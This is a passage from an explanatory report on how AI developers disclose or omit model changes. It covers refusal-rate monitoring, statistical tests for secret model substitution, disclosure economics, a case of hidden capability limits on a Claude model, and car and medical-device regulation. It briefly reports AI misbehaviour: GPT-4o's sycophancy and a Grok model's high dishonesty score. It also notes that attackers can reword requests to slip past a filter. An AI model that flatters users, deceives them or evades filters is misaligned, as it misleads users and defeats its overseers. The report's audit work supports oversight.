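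The researchers selected only about ten pages for each topic, so the rise for Israel may represent just four more refusals, and GPT-5's rise for abortion came from two pages. These rises could be due to chance, since GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 5.6% of the pages, sometimes repeating a page and sometimes refusing to.

To check the abortion result, the researchers ran several prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1:

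| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular monitoring | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The reruns make it much less likely that GPT-4.1's refusals of the first two pages were a fluke. They also expose a weakness in AI Watchman's regular monitoring, which had recorded no refusal of "Anti-abortion movements" even though GPT-4.1 refused it three times out of four. The evidence for the Israel pages is weaker because the researchers report no similar reruns of them.

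The researchers do not know why the refusals increased. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but many other things happened then too. The model's stated reasons do not help much either. GPT-4.1 cited the page's length in about 70% of its refusals, but more than 380 times it repeated a page longer than one it had refused for that reason. A change in how the model handles long texts could therefore look like a new policy on a political subject.

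AI Watchman also detects written refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat". When OpenAI moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the researchers had to compile an almost entirely new list. A monitor that kept the old list could have recorded a drop in refusals when only their wording had changed.

Repeating the tests would solve some of these problems, but it is expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that running every test once a week would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Running each prompt 100 times would raise that to more than a million dollars. It would be cheaper to run everything once and repeat only the prompts whose results seem to have changed, as Dai and colleagues did for prompts about abortion. But this would miss changes that don't show up in the single run.

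### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Statistical tests can show whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. For example, a researcher might ask a model the same question ten times in March and ten times in April, and get one refusal in March and seven in April.

If nothing changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the eight refusals could have fallen in either month. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 answers into two groups of ten, and 3,652 of them produce a gap of at least six refusals:

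3,652 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 0.02

In this permutation test, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that something changed. Researchers often treat a result below 5% as significant, but applying that rule to all 52 of AI Watchman's categories would produce an average of two or three false alarms per round even if nothing had changed.

Refusals are easy to count, but a change of model may affect answers in subtler ways. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for whether two sets of complete texts come from the same model. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

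MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If one model wrote both sets, texts from different sets should be about as similar as texts from the same set, so the result should be close to zero. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, as in the permutation test, to see how large the result becomes by chance.

Such tests can raise a false alarm when nothing changed, or miss a real change. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD test had very little power against some subtle changes. When a provider used a compressed version of a smaller model, the test detected it less than 20% of the time, and usually only about as often as it would raise a false alarm. The test also found large differences between copies of the same model from reputable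 providers, apparently because the providers ran it on different software.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another approach. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the provider and many from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and records where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks of the provider's answers over many prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. This test outperformed maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the same number of requests to the provider.

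*API-TAIL* (2026) evaluated both older tests under more realistic conditions, in which an honest provider may adjust the randomness of a model's answers or add a system prompt without telling anyone. When calibrated to tolerate such adjustments, neither test ever detected a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

*API-TAIL* proposes a test based on how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Changing a setting tends to make all the answers more or less surprising, while occasional use of another model leaves most answers normal and makes a few very unusual. The test therefore adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that are still extremely surprising. The researchers tried it on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it:

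| Model and conditions | Highest false-alarm rate for an honest provider | Power when another model answers 10% of 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, ordinary use | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, short answers | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, ordinary use | 6.9% | 100% |

For short answers from Qwen, an alarm is good evidence that the provider substituted another model, with a likelihood ratio of at least 9 in favour of substitution (33 ÷ 3.5). Passing the test is only weak evidence against substitution, because the same ratio is then about 0.7 (67 ÷ 96.5).

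The table gives the test's power against only one substitute per model. In ordinary use, the test never detected the previous release of Qwen when the researchers took its answers from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for unannounced updates, because a developer's next version is likely to resemble its last one. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude or the models in ChatGPT. For those models, outsiders have to compare new answers with ones they saved earlier.

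### Finding the cause of a difference

Even a highly significant result shows only that the answers changed. Outsiders can narrow down the cause by varying one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the question many times on the same day | Answers vary as much within a day as between dates |
| A filter | Examine the form of the refusals | An error code or identical stock message replaces the answer |
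| The app's system prompt | Ask the same questions through the API | The app's answers changed but the API's did not |
| Randomness settings | Ask about many unrelated subjects | All the answers became more or less varied together |
| The model itself | Keep the prompt and settings fixed on the API | The difference persists across repetitions |

GPT-5 refused some of AI Watchman's pages in ordinary sentences, but for others the API returned an error stating that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons". The error suggests that a separate filter blocked those requests.

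A changed model is the hardest cause to confirm, because outsiders mostly have to rule out the other causes. A provider can add hidden instructions to its API as well as its app, or change the software that runs the model. If a developer publishes its old system prompts, outsiders can test the prompt's effect directly, as the New York Times did with Grok.

### Combining documents with tests

To call a change unannounced, an outsider needs evidence that the model's behavior changed and that the developer did not announce it. AI Watchman's results show that GPT-4.1 became more likely to refuse pages about abortion in September 2025, but not what OpenAI had told the public. Dated copies of OpenAI's policies and release notes can show that, provided the archive covers every page where OpenAI might have announced the change.

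Combining the two can also show that a developer may have broken a commitment. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model.

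The scores showed that performance had jumped, and the framework required new evaluations after such a jump. Outsiders needed both to see that new evaluations were required, and together they gave The Midas Project good reason to ask Google for the results. They do not prove that Google used a new model, since longer reasoning can also raise a score, or that it skipped the evaluations.

In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% for dishonesty on the MASK test. A week earlier, the company had set a limit of 50% in its safety framework. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders can dispute that argument only if they know what the framework said at the time. The current version no longer contains the limit, so anyone who read only that version would not know that the score had exceeded it.

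## Why developers leave things out

Economic theory suggests that companies should find it hard to stay silent about the quality of their products. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if customers assume the worst of a company that says nothing, all but the worst companies have a reason to disclose their quality. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure makes the companies that are still silent look worse.

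### How silence should unravel

Suppose four developers have safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each wants readers to think as highly of it as possible and can prove its own score without effort or expense. Readers know the four scores but not which developer has which.

If all four stay silent, readers expect the average, 50, from each. The developers with 80 and 60 can improve on that by publishing. Readers then expect 30 from the two that are still silent, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Readers can now work out that the last developer has 20, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

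The argument assumes that readers notice omissions, know that every developer has a score, and can check what a developer publishes. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI safety records.

Big Think points out that people sometimes fail to realise that a business may reveal only its good news. Suppose three-quarters of readers overlook the silence and still expect 50, while the rest correctly expect 30 from the two silent developers. The average expectation is then:

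0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 45

The developer with 40 would now lose by publishing. Silence is especially easy to overlook in a changelog, where nothing marks a missing entry.

Readers may also not know whether a developer has anything to report, a problem that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose each developer has only an even chance of having run the safety test, and cannot prove it if it hasn't. Readers should still expect 50 from an untested developer. If developers that scored 40 or 20 hide among the untested ones, readers should expect this from a silent developer:

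(0.5 × 50 + 0.125 × 40 + 0.125 × 20) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 43

Again, a developer with 40 does better by staying silent. For instance, when OpenAI said nothing about GPT-4o's sycophancy, outsiders could not have known that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

If readers cannot check what developers publish, the developer with 20 can claim to have 80. Readers would then learn no more from a claim of 80 than from silence, even when the claim is true.

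The theory also assumes that all readers want the same thing. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) consider companies that are unsure what their audience prefers. For example, a developer might hesitate to publish how often its model refuses requests, because a high rate could reassure a regulator but put off a customer. They also cite research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants rated somewhat lower disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A company may therefore stay silent because it is confident in its reputation as well as because it has something to hide.

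### The case for leaving things out

Disclosure also carries risks that the simplest version of the theory leaves out, including legal ones. If a developer writes that an update made its model worse at responding to suicidal users, a bereaved family could use the entry in court to show that the company knew about the problem. Precise promises carry a similar risk. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework over GPT-5.3-Codex because the framework contained a specific requirement.

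But leaving a problem out is legally risky too, since the same family could argue that the company knew of a danger and failed to warn them. Anthropic did report a regression in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handle some conversations about suicide, so the legal risk of disclosing a problem does not always prevent disclosure. Companies seldom admit to omitting something on legal advice, so this motive is hard to document in any particular case.

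Competition is another motive. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. In the model, an advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often.

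This example uses Ding's equations with invented numbers. Advanced laboratories make 60% of dangerous findings. A rival is willing to speed up only if at least half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1. A laboratory that prepares a warning loses between 0 and 5 units in doing so, with every amount equally likely.

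| | Laboratory gains 1 unit by warning | Laboratory gains 2 units by warning |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratory warns after a finding | 10% | 20% |
| Less advanced laboratory warns after a finding | 15% | 30% |
| Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |
| Rival speeds up after a warning | 25% | 50% |
| Findings that lead a rival to speed up | 3% | 12% |

In the first column, for example, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 2 × 25% = 0.5 units from its rival's reaction. So it warns only if preparing the warning uses less than the remaining 0.5 units, which happens 10% of the time.

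If a government subsidy doubled the gain, the government would get twice as many warnings, but rivals would speed up four times as often. An observer who only counted the warnings and checked how advanced their senders were would not see that rivals were speeding up more often.

The model is not a general argument for silence. Ding finds that when a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk, even though they sometimes speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel for reports can also make rivals much less likely to react to each public warning.

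Some evidence suggests that developers react to news of one another's progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But public records do not show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule. Any claim that a particular developer has withheld a warning for competitive reasons is also conjecture.

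The most ordinary reason for leaving something out is to keep the release notes short. Most readers want to know what the product now does, and a complete list of changes would make the important ones harder to find. This is a good reason to keep the main announcement short, but not to withhold the full list, which a developer can publish on a linked page. Brevity also does not explain why developers somewhat less often announce changes that weaken their safety frameworks than changes that strengthen them.

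A developer may also worry that describing a safeguard will help people defeat it. If attackers know exactly what a filter looks for, they can reword a request until it gets through. Open-source maintainers delay describing a security flaw for a similar reason, but they usually intend to explain it once users have had time to install the fix, whereas a developer that keeps a safeguard secret may never explain it.

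*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues from the history of computer security that giving outside researchers access to a system can make it more robust. It adds that many prominent AI tools have terms of service that forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws. Keeping a safeguard secret therefore harms the safeguard itself, because fewer honest people will find its weaknesses. A developer can often avoid much of that harm by disclosing that the safeguard exists and what it is for, while keeping its exact triggers private.

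### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a safeguard detected a request in its field, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was supposed to receive a notice.

A fourth safeguard covered requests about developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

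Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This average is a poor guide to the effect on those organisations, which depends on how much traffic they produce. The limits could affect up to 30% of their requests if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or up to 3% if they produced 1%.

Anthropic disclosed the limits in the system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the card as 319 pages long and the relevant paragraph as "buried" in it. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but a copy from 13 June covers only the three visible ones. The only edit noted in that copy concerns virus research, so the original post probably omitted the hidden limits too. The post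 also said that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in sessions that did not fall back to Opus, so users who saw no notice would reasonably have concluded that they were getting Fable 5's full ability.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for having the limits and for hiding them. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

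Anthropic explained the secrecy only after people objected. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), it said that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take time to build. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives the strongest version of this argument. People trying to evade a safeguard can learn from each visible block which requests trigger it, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. But the commentary concludes that hiding the limits was still a serious mistake, because far more people would worry about them than would ever encounter them. It argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive.

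The programmer Jonathon Ready, who trains small AI models for a travel app, was one of the first people to draw attention to the passage. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) explained that after a bad answer he could not tell whether Claude was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect. The limits were probably not aimed at work like his, but Anthropic had not clearly defined what they covered.

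Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling Anthropic "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour.

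Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days of the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, or programmers would receive a reason for the refusal. This dealt with Ready's main objection but not Howard's, since the restriction remained. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

The case is evidence of both candour and poor judgement. Anthropic could have left the paragraph out, and outsiders would have struggled to detect a change affecting 0.03% of traffic. The disclosure therefore suggests that the company did not want to hide the policy completely. But Anthropic put the information where few customers would look, and left it out of a post that was presented as covering every new safeguard. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic also wanted to stop the model from revealing trade secrets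 it had learned in training. That is possible, but the commenter offered no direct evidence.

### Whether exposure discourages promises

Anthropic would probably have avoided the outcry if it had not published the paragraph. Other developers might conclude that they should not hide limits from users, or that they should not write about the limits. Critics who expose broken promises face a similar difficulty, because a company can avoid breaking promises by making fewer or vaguer ones.

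Suppose outsiders agree on ten practices that every developer should follow. Developer A promises to follow all ten and follows eight. Developer B promises nothing and follows three. A list of broken promises would have two entries for A and none for B, although A is the more careful company.

The usual reply is that critics can mark down missing and vague promises too. They might give 2 points for a specific promise that a developer keeps and 0 for a vague or missing one. Breaking a promise should cost something, because people may have relied on it, but the penalty need not discourage a developer from making one. If a developer has an 80% chance of keeping a promise, its expected score from making it is:

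0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × penalty

The result is positive as long as the penalty is below 8 points, four times the reward for keeping the promise, so up to that point the developer would still do better to make the promise than to replace it with something vague.

Stelling and colleagues already score safety frameworks partly in this way, since a company gets little credit for a commitment it leaves out. But a broken promise makes a better news story than a low score, so publicity may still favour companies that promise little. Critics also have to decide what counts as specific, and companies will dispute their decisions.

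There is little direct evidence that exposure has made AI developers promise less. In the closest example, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, then removed the limit ten months later. The order of events fits the argument, but xAI also removed its numerical limit for biology and chemistry, which was not part of that dispute, so it may have decided against numerical limits in general. Anthropic gave other reasons for ending its pause commitment.

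### Records written for people who are watching

Developers know that outsiders now read their changelogs and compare their documents. They can respond by improving the record, or by publishing documents that satisfy these readers but tell them little. Zhu warns that if the law required developers to list their changes, some might comply only in form, for example with a redline that marks every edit without flagging the important ones.

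Anthropic's revision of the Fable 5 system card on 11 June shows how an important edit can get lost even if nobody intends it. Anthropic listed six smaller items, including a switch to American spelling and some formatting corrections, before the change to the hidden limits. The entry about the limits is the longest and names the sections that changed, so a careful reader of the changelog would find it. Someone with only a redline would have had to find the edit among all the changes from "behaviour" to "behavior".

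The entry also leaves out the most controversial fact, which is that users had previously been unable to see the safeguards working. Anthropic wrote that it had "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and that they now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. On Zhu's scale, this would probably count as a partial announcement. Readers can find the old wording in Willison's and Ready's quotations.

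A developer can keep a promise to announce updates by publishing generic entries that contain little information. OpenAI now announces even small updates, as it promised after the GPT-4o episode, but its model release notes from January to August 2026 contain nothing about safety testing. More frequent entries are therefore weak evidence of greater openness about safety.

Commits can similarly become less informative if a developer combines many edits under one message, as OpenAI appears to do with its Model Spec. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this to frustrate outsiders, but readers lose the same information whatever the reason.

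Developers could also game the silent revision rate, because Zhu accepts an announcement that covers a whole group of commitments. Suppose a developer weakens ten security commitments. Its strict rate for those changes is 100% if it says nothing, but could fall to zero if it writes "we have relaxed our security commitments", although readers would still not know which ones had changed. No developer is known to have done this, but the risk would grow if regulators set targets for the rate.

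Outsiders can make such tactics less effective. They can standardise spelling and formatting before comparing two documents, so that only changes in wording remain. They can also check a random sample of commitments against the changelog, without telling the developer beforehand which ones they will check.

Researchers would need to compare a record before and after it began to get attention to find out whether the attention changed it. Journalists first made heavy use of xAI's public prompt history in July 2025, and xAI last updated it that November. We would have more reason to suspect a connection if the updates had stopped within days of the coverage. Since the last one came four months later, it is just as plausible that the person who copied the prompts by hand moved on to other work.

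## Lessons from regulated disclosure in finance, cars and medical devices

Apart from what recent AI laws require, AI developers choose which changes to include in their release notes. But companies that sell shares, cars or medical devices in the United States must report some changes defined by law, and regulators can demand the documents behind a report. These companies have also been reporting for decades, which gives researchers enough material to test whether the records predict anything.

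### Company filings and "Lazy Prices"

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the US file an annual report, the 10-K, and three shorter quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC prescribes the sections, such as risk factors and legal proceedings, so readers can find the same subject in the same place each year. In a quarterly report, larger companies must also disclose any material changes to the risk factors in their last 10-K. Companies must report some events sooner, generally within four business days, such as replacing their auditor or losing their chief executive.

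Independent auditors check a company's accounts but do not verify its description of risks in the same way. SEC staff review each company's filings at least once every three years and later publish their questions and the company's answers.

A company that leaves out required information may face SEC action or a shareholder lawsuit. Harvard Magazine (2019) notes that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to include even minor details. The Supreme Court narrowed that threat in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), holding that shareholders can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

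The best-known study of changes in these reports is by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*. They collected about 87,000 annual and 258,000 quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 and compared each one with the company's report for the same period a year earlier. They used four measures of similarity, of which the simplest to calculate is Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = distinct words that appear in both texts ÷ distinct words that appear in either

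In their example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words, for a similarity of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two of eight distinct words with the first sentence, for a similarity of 0.25. The other measures use how often each word appears, how many edits would turn one text into the other, or how much text a word processor marks as changed.

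Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed least and betting against the group that had changed most. With companies weighted by size, this strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to about 7% a year. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 22% a year, but that comes from changes to the risk factors section alone. The researchers describe their results for individual sections as suggestive, because those results varied with the method.

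Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, but those of the two groups diverged over the next six months, and the gap did not close afterwards. Baxter, a maker of medical products, is an example. Its annual report of 23 February 2010 used the word "recall" 50% more often than the previous year's and warned of "substantial" extra charges related to its Colleague infusion pumps. The share price did not move. In late April and early May, the New York Times reported on tighter regulation of such pumps and then on a recall of Baxter's pumps, and the shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

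Automated text analysis classed 86% of the changes as negative. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because shareholders sue more often over hidden bad news than hidden good news. By contrast, Zhu found that AI developers were somewhat less likely to announce revisions that weakened their safety frameworks than ones that strengthened them. Legal liability may explain some of the difference, though the two studies measure different things.

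The researchers attribute the slow reaction to inattention and tested this in two ways. Using the SEC's download records, they found a weaker effect for companies whose investors more often downloaded both the new report and the previous year's, although the result was statistically significant for only two of the four measures. The effect also came mainly from reports without explicit comparisons such as "compared to last year". About a third of reports contained such phrases. Investors seem to notice a change more readily when the company points it out.

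Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) qualify this explanation in *Attentive Options Traders*. They found that after a company made large changes to its annual report, put options, which gain value when the share price falls, became more expensive relative to options that pay off when it rises. The reaction was concentrated in reports whose changes contained more negative words, so some traders were evidently reading them. The delay in share prices was also insignificant for companies without traded options. Cheng and colleagues argue that informed investors use options where they can, and that the information then takes time to reach the share price. The problem may therefore be mainly that the people who read the reports have little effect on everyone else.

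The original finding has held up in later data. Nguyen and Shim (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested Jaccard similarity on the 1,000 largest US companies. From 1995 to 2025, the third whose reports changed most trailed the market by about 1.5% a year, and the third whose reports changed least beat it by 1.4%. The gap was wider after 2014, when the original data ended. The researchers work for an investment firm with an interest in such signals, but they also report that this one gave little warning of the collapses of Enron, WorldCom and Silicon Valley Bank, because fraudsters conceal problems and a bank run can happen between two reports.

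One of their explanations is that investors demand a higher return for holding companies whose rewritten reports signal uncertainty. This does not fit the data, because those shares should then earn more afterwards, and they earned less.

The method would work poorly on AI safety frameworks. If a developer changes "we will test" to "we may test", and both "will" and "may" appear elsewhere in both versions, the Jaccard similarity stays the same. The measure can show how much a company has rewritten, but not whether it has weakened a promise. Cohen and colleagues could check hundreds of thousands of reports against later share prices and profits, but researchers have no comparable measure of how safely an AI developer later behaved.

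### The Tesla update of September 2021

US carmakers can change a car's software without prior approval. But if a maker learns of a safety defect, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall the cars. It can make the repair through a remote update, but it must still file a public notice that describes the defect, the affected cars and the remedy.

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes between emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The inquiry covered 765,000 cars. In late September, Tesla sent some cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall.

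On 12 October NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla asking why. It reminded the company that a maker must file within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a defect, and that this also applies when a remote update reduces the danger. It then asked for:

- a chronology of the events and internal studies that led to the update, including the incidents that motivated it
- the models that received it, and the reasons for choosing them
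- Tesla's assessment of whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation
- Tesla's technical or legal reasons, if it did not intend to file a recall

AI developers' release notes seldom answer questions like these. NHTSA could also fine Tesla up to $22,992 a day, to a maximum of about $115 million, for not answering.

The public can read NHTSA's questions to Tesla but not Tesla's answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) explains that no public version is available because Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response. The notice has the same date as the letter but does not identify which request Tesla was answering. According to InsideEVs, Tesla had also requested confidentiality for all of its partial response to an earlier letter. NHTSA filed an identical notice in February 2022.

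The investigation widened to cover whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyzes 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, mostly because they lacked data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

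NHTSA discussed these findings with Tesla, and in December 2023 the company recalled 2,031,220 cars. The recall concerned Autopilot's weak controls on driver attention, so it did not settle whether Tesla should have filed the emergency-light update as a recall two years earlier.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed related to the defect, and the agency wanted to know, much as it had in 2021, why these were not part of the recall.

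By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is good evidence that the remedy reached the cars, but it does not show that drivers became more attentive.

### How Tesla and NHTSA have handled later updates

Tesla has since filed recalls for several faults that it repaired remotely. Within three weeks of the October 2021 letter, it recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to its Full Self-Driving software caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking.

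In another case the recall came long after the repair. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because their power steering could fail, and that it fixed the fault with a remote update. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix*, a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, dates the update's start to 19 October 2023 and the recall notice to 19 February 2025. If these dates are right, Tesla began repairing cars 16 months before the public recall notice. The delay does not prove that Tesla broke the five-day rule, because the deadline depends on when the company knew, or should have known, that the fault was a safety defect.

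Some safety updates never lead to a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into minor crashes involving a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency considered the incidents too rare and mild to justify further action. The public file nevertheless describes all six of Tesla's updates in detail. According to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), an update on 6 February 2025 improved the car's reaction to moving gates by changing how it reconstructs nearby objects. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

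The agency has also kept asking what an update would have prevented. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time, and said it would examine Tesla's changes to that function. Just Auto reports that Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a software update might have affected three of the crashes if the cars had already had it. An AI developer could do a similar analysis by running an updated model on conversations in which the old one caused harm.

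The recall rule depends heavily on judgement, because a maker must decide whether a risk is unreasonable before the duty applies. Its main strength is that NHTSA can question that decision and demand the maker's internal records. Outsiders may still have to wait years for the results.

### The UN regulation on software updates

UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, requires carmakers to keep records of every update, whether or not there is a defect. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use it.

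A carmaker must first show an approval authority that it has a reliable system for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker then has to document:

- its purpose
- which systems and functions it may affect, and which of these are subject to official approval
- whether it affects the car's compliance with the approved requirements, and whether the maker sought a new approval
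- which cars will receive it, and whether it is compatible with their existing software and hardware
- how the maker tested it, and under what conditions cars can install it safely

If an update affects a characteristic that the authority approved, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing it. The maker must also keep a register of the software versions that each regulated function uses before and after the update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files.

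The regulation introduced an identification number for the software behind a regulated function, such as steering. The carmaker changes the number when a software change requires a new or extended approval, and an inspector can usually read it through the car's diagnostic port. By contrast, a name such as OpenAI's "chat-latest" stays the same when the model behind it changes.

Drivers receive only a short notice of what an update is for and how it changes the car's functions. The carmaker keeps the full file and must give it to the authority on request. Outsiders therefore cannot easily test whether the regulation has made updates safer.

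### Software changes in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness.

In guidance from 2017, the FDA turned this broad test into a series of questions about software changes. The maker asks whether a change could create or alter a risk of significant harm, whether it adds or alters a safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect the device's clinical performance. If any answer is yes, the maker generally needs a new clearance. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually does not require one.

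If a medical device maker decides that a change does not need FDA clearance, it must record its reasons. So even when the maker does not report a change, there is a document that FDA inspectors can ask to see.

A separate rule covers repairs to devices already in use. If a maker corrects a device to reduce a health risk, it must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days, even if the correction is a software update. If it decides that a correction does not need reporting, it must keep a record of why. The FDA can respond to violations with public warning letters, and can ask a court to have products seized or to stop their sale.

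These rules are awkward for AI devices, whose makers may want to retrain them often. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new clearance, as long as it follows the plan.

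Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sells a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the program still detects at least 92% of cases on a fixed test set. If a retrained version detects 91%, the company cannot release it under the plan, even if it is better in other respects. The company also could not use the plan to offer the program for children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

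A medical device maker commits to the pass mark in its plan before it knows the result, and it generally needs the FDA's agreement to change the plan. AI developers' safety frameworks also contain thresholds, but a developer can change them without outside approval, as xAI did when it removed its numerical limits in June 2026. The public usually sees only a summary of a device maker's plan, so the main protection is the FDA's review.

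### The hidden reports of device failures

Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, as well as some malfunctions, normally within 30 days. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems.

For about two decades, the FDA's MAUDE database was much less complete than it looked, because the agency allowed some device makers to report well-known problems in periodic summaries that it did not add to MAUDE. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from 2016, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions.

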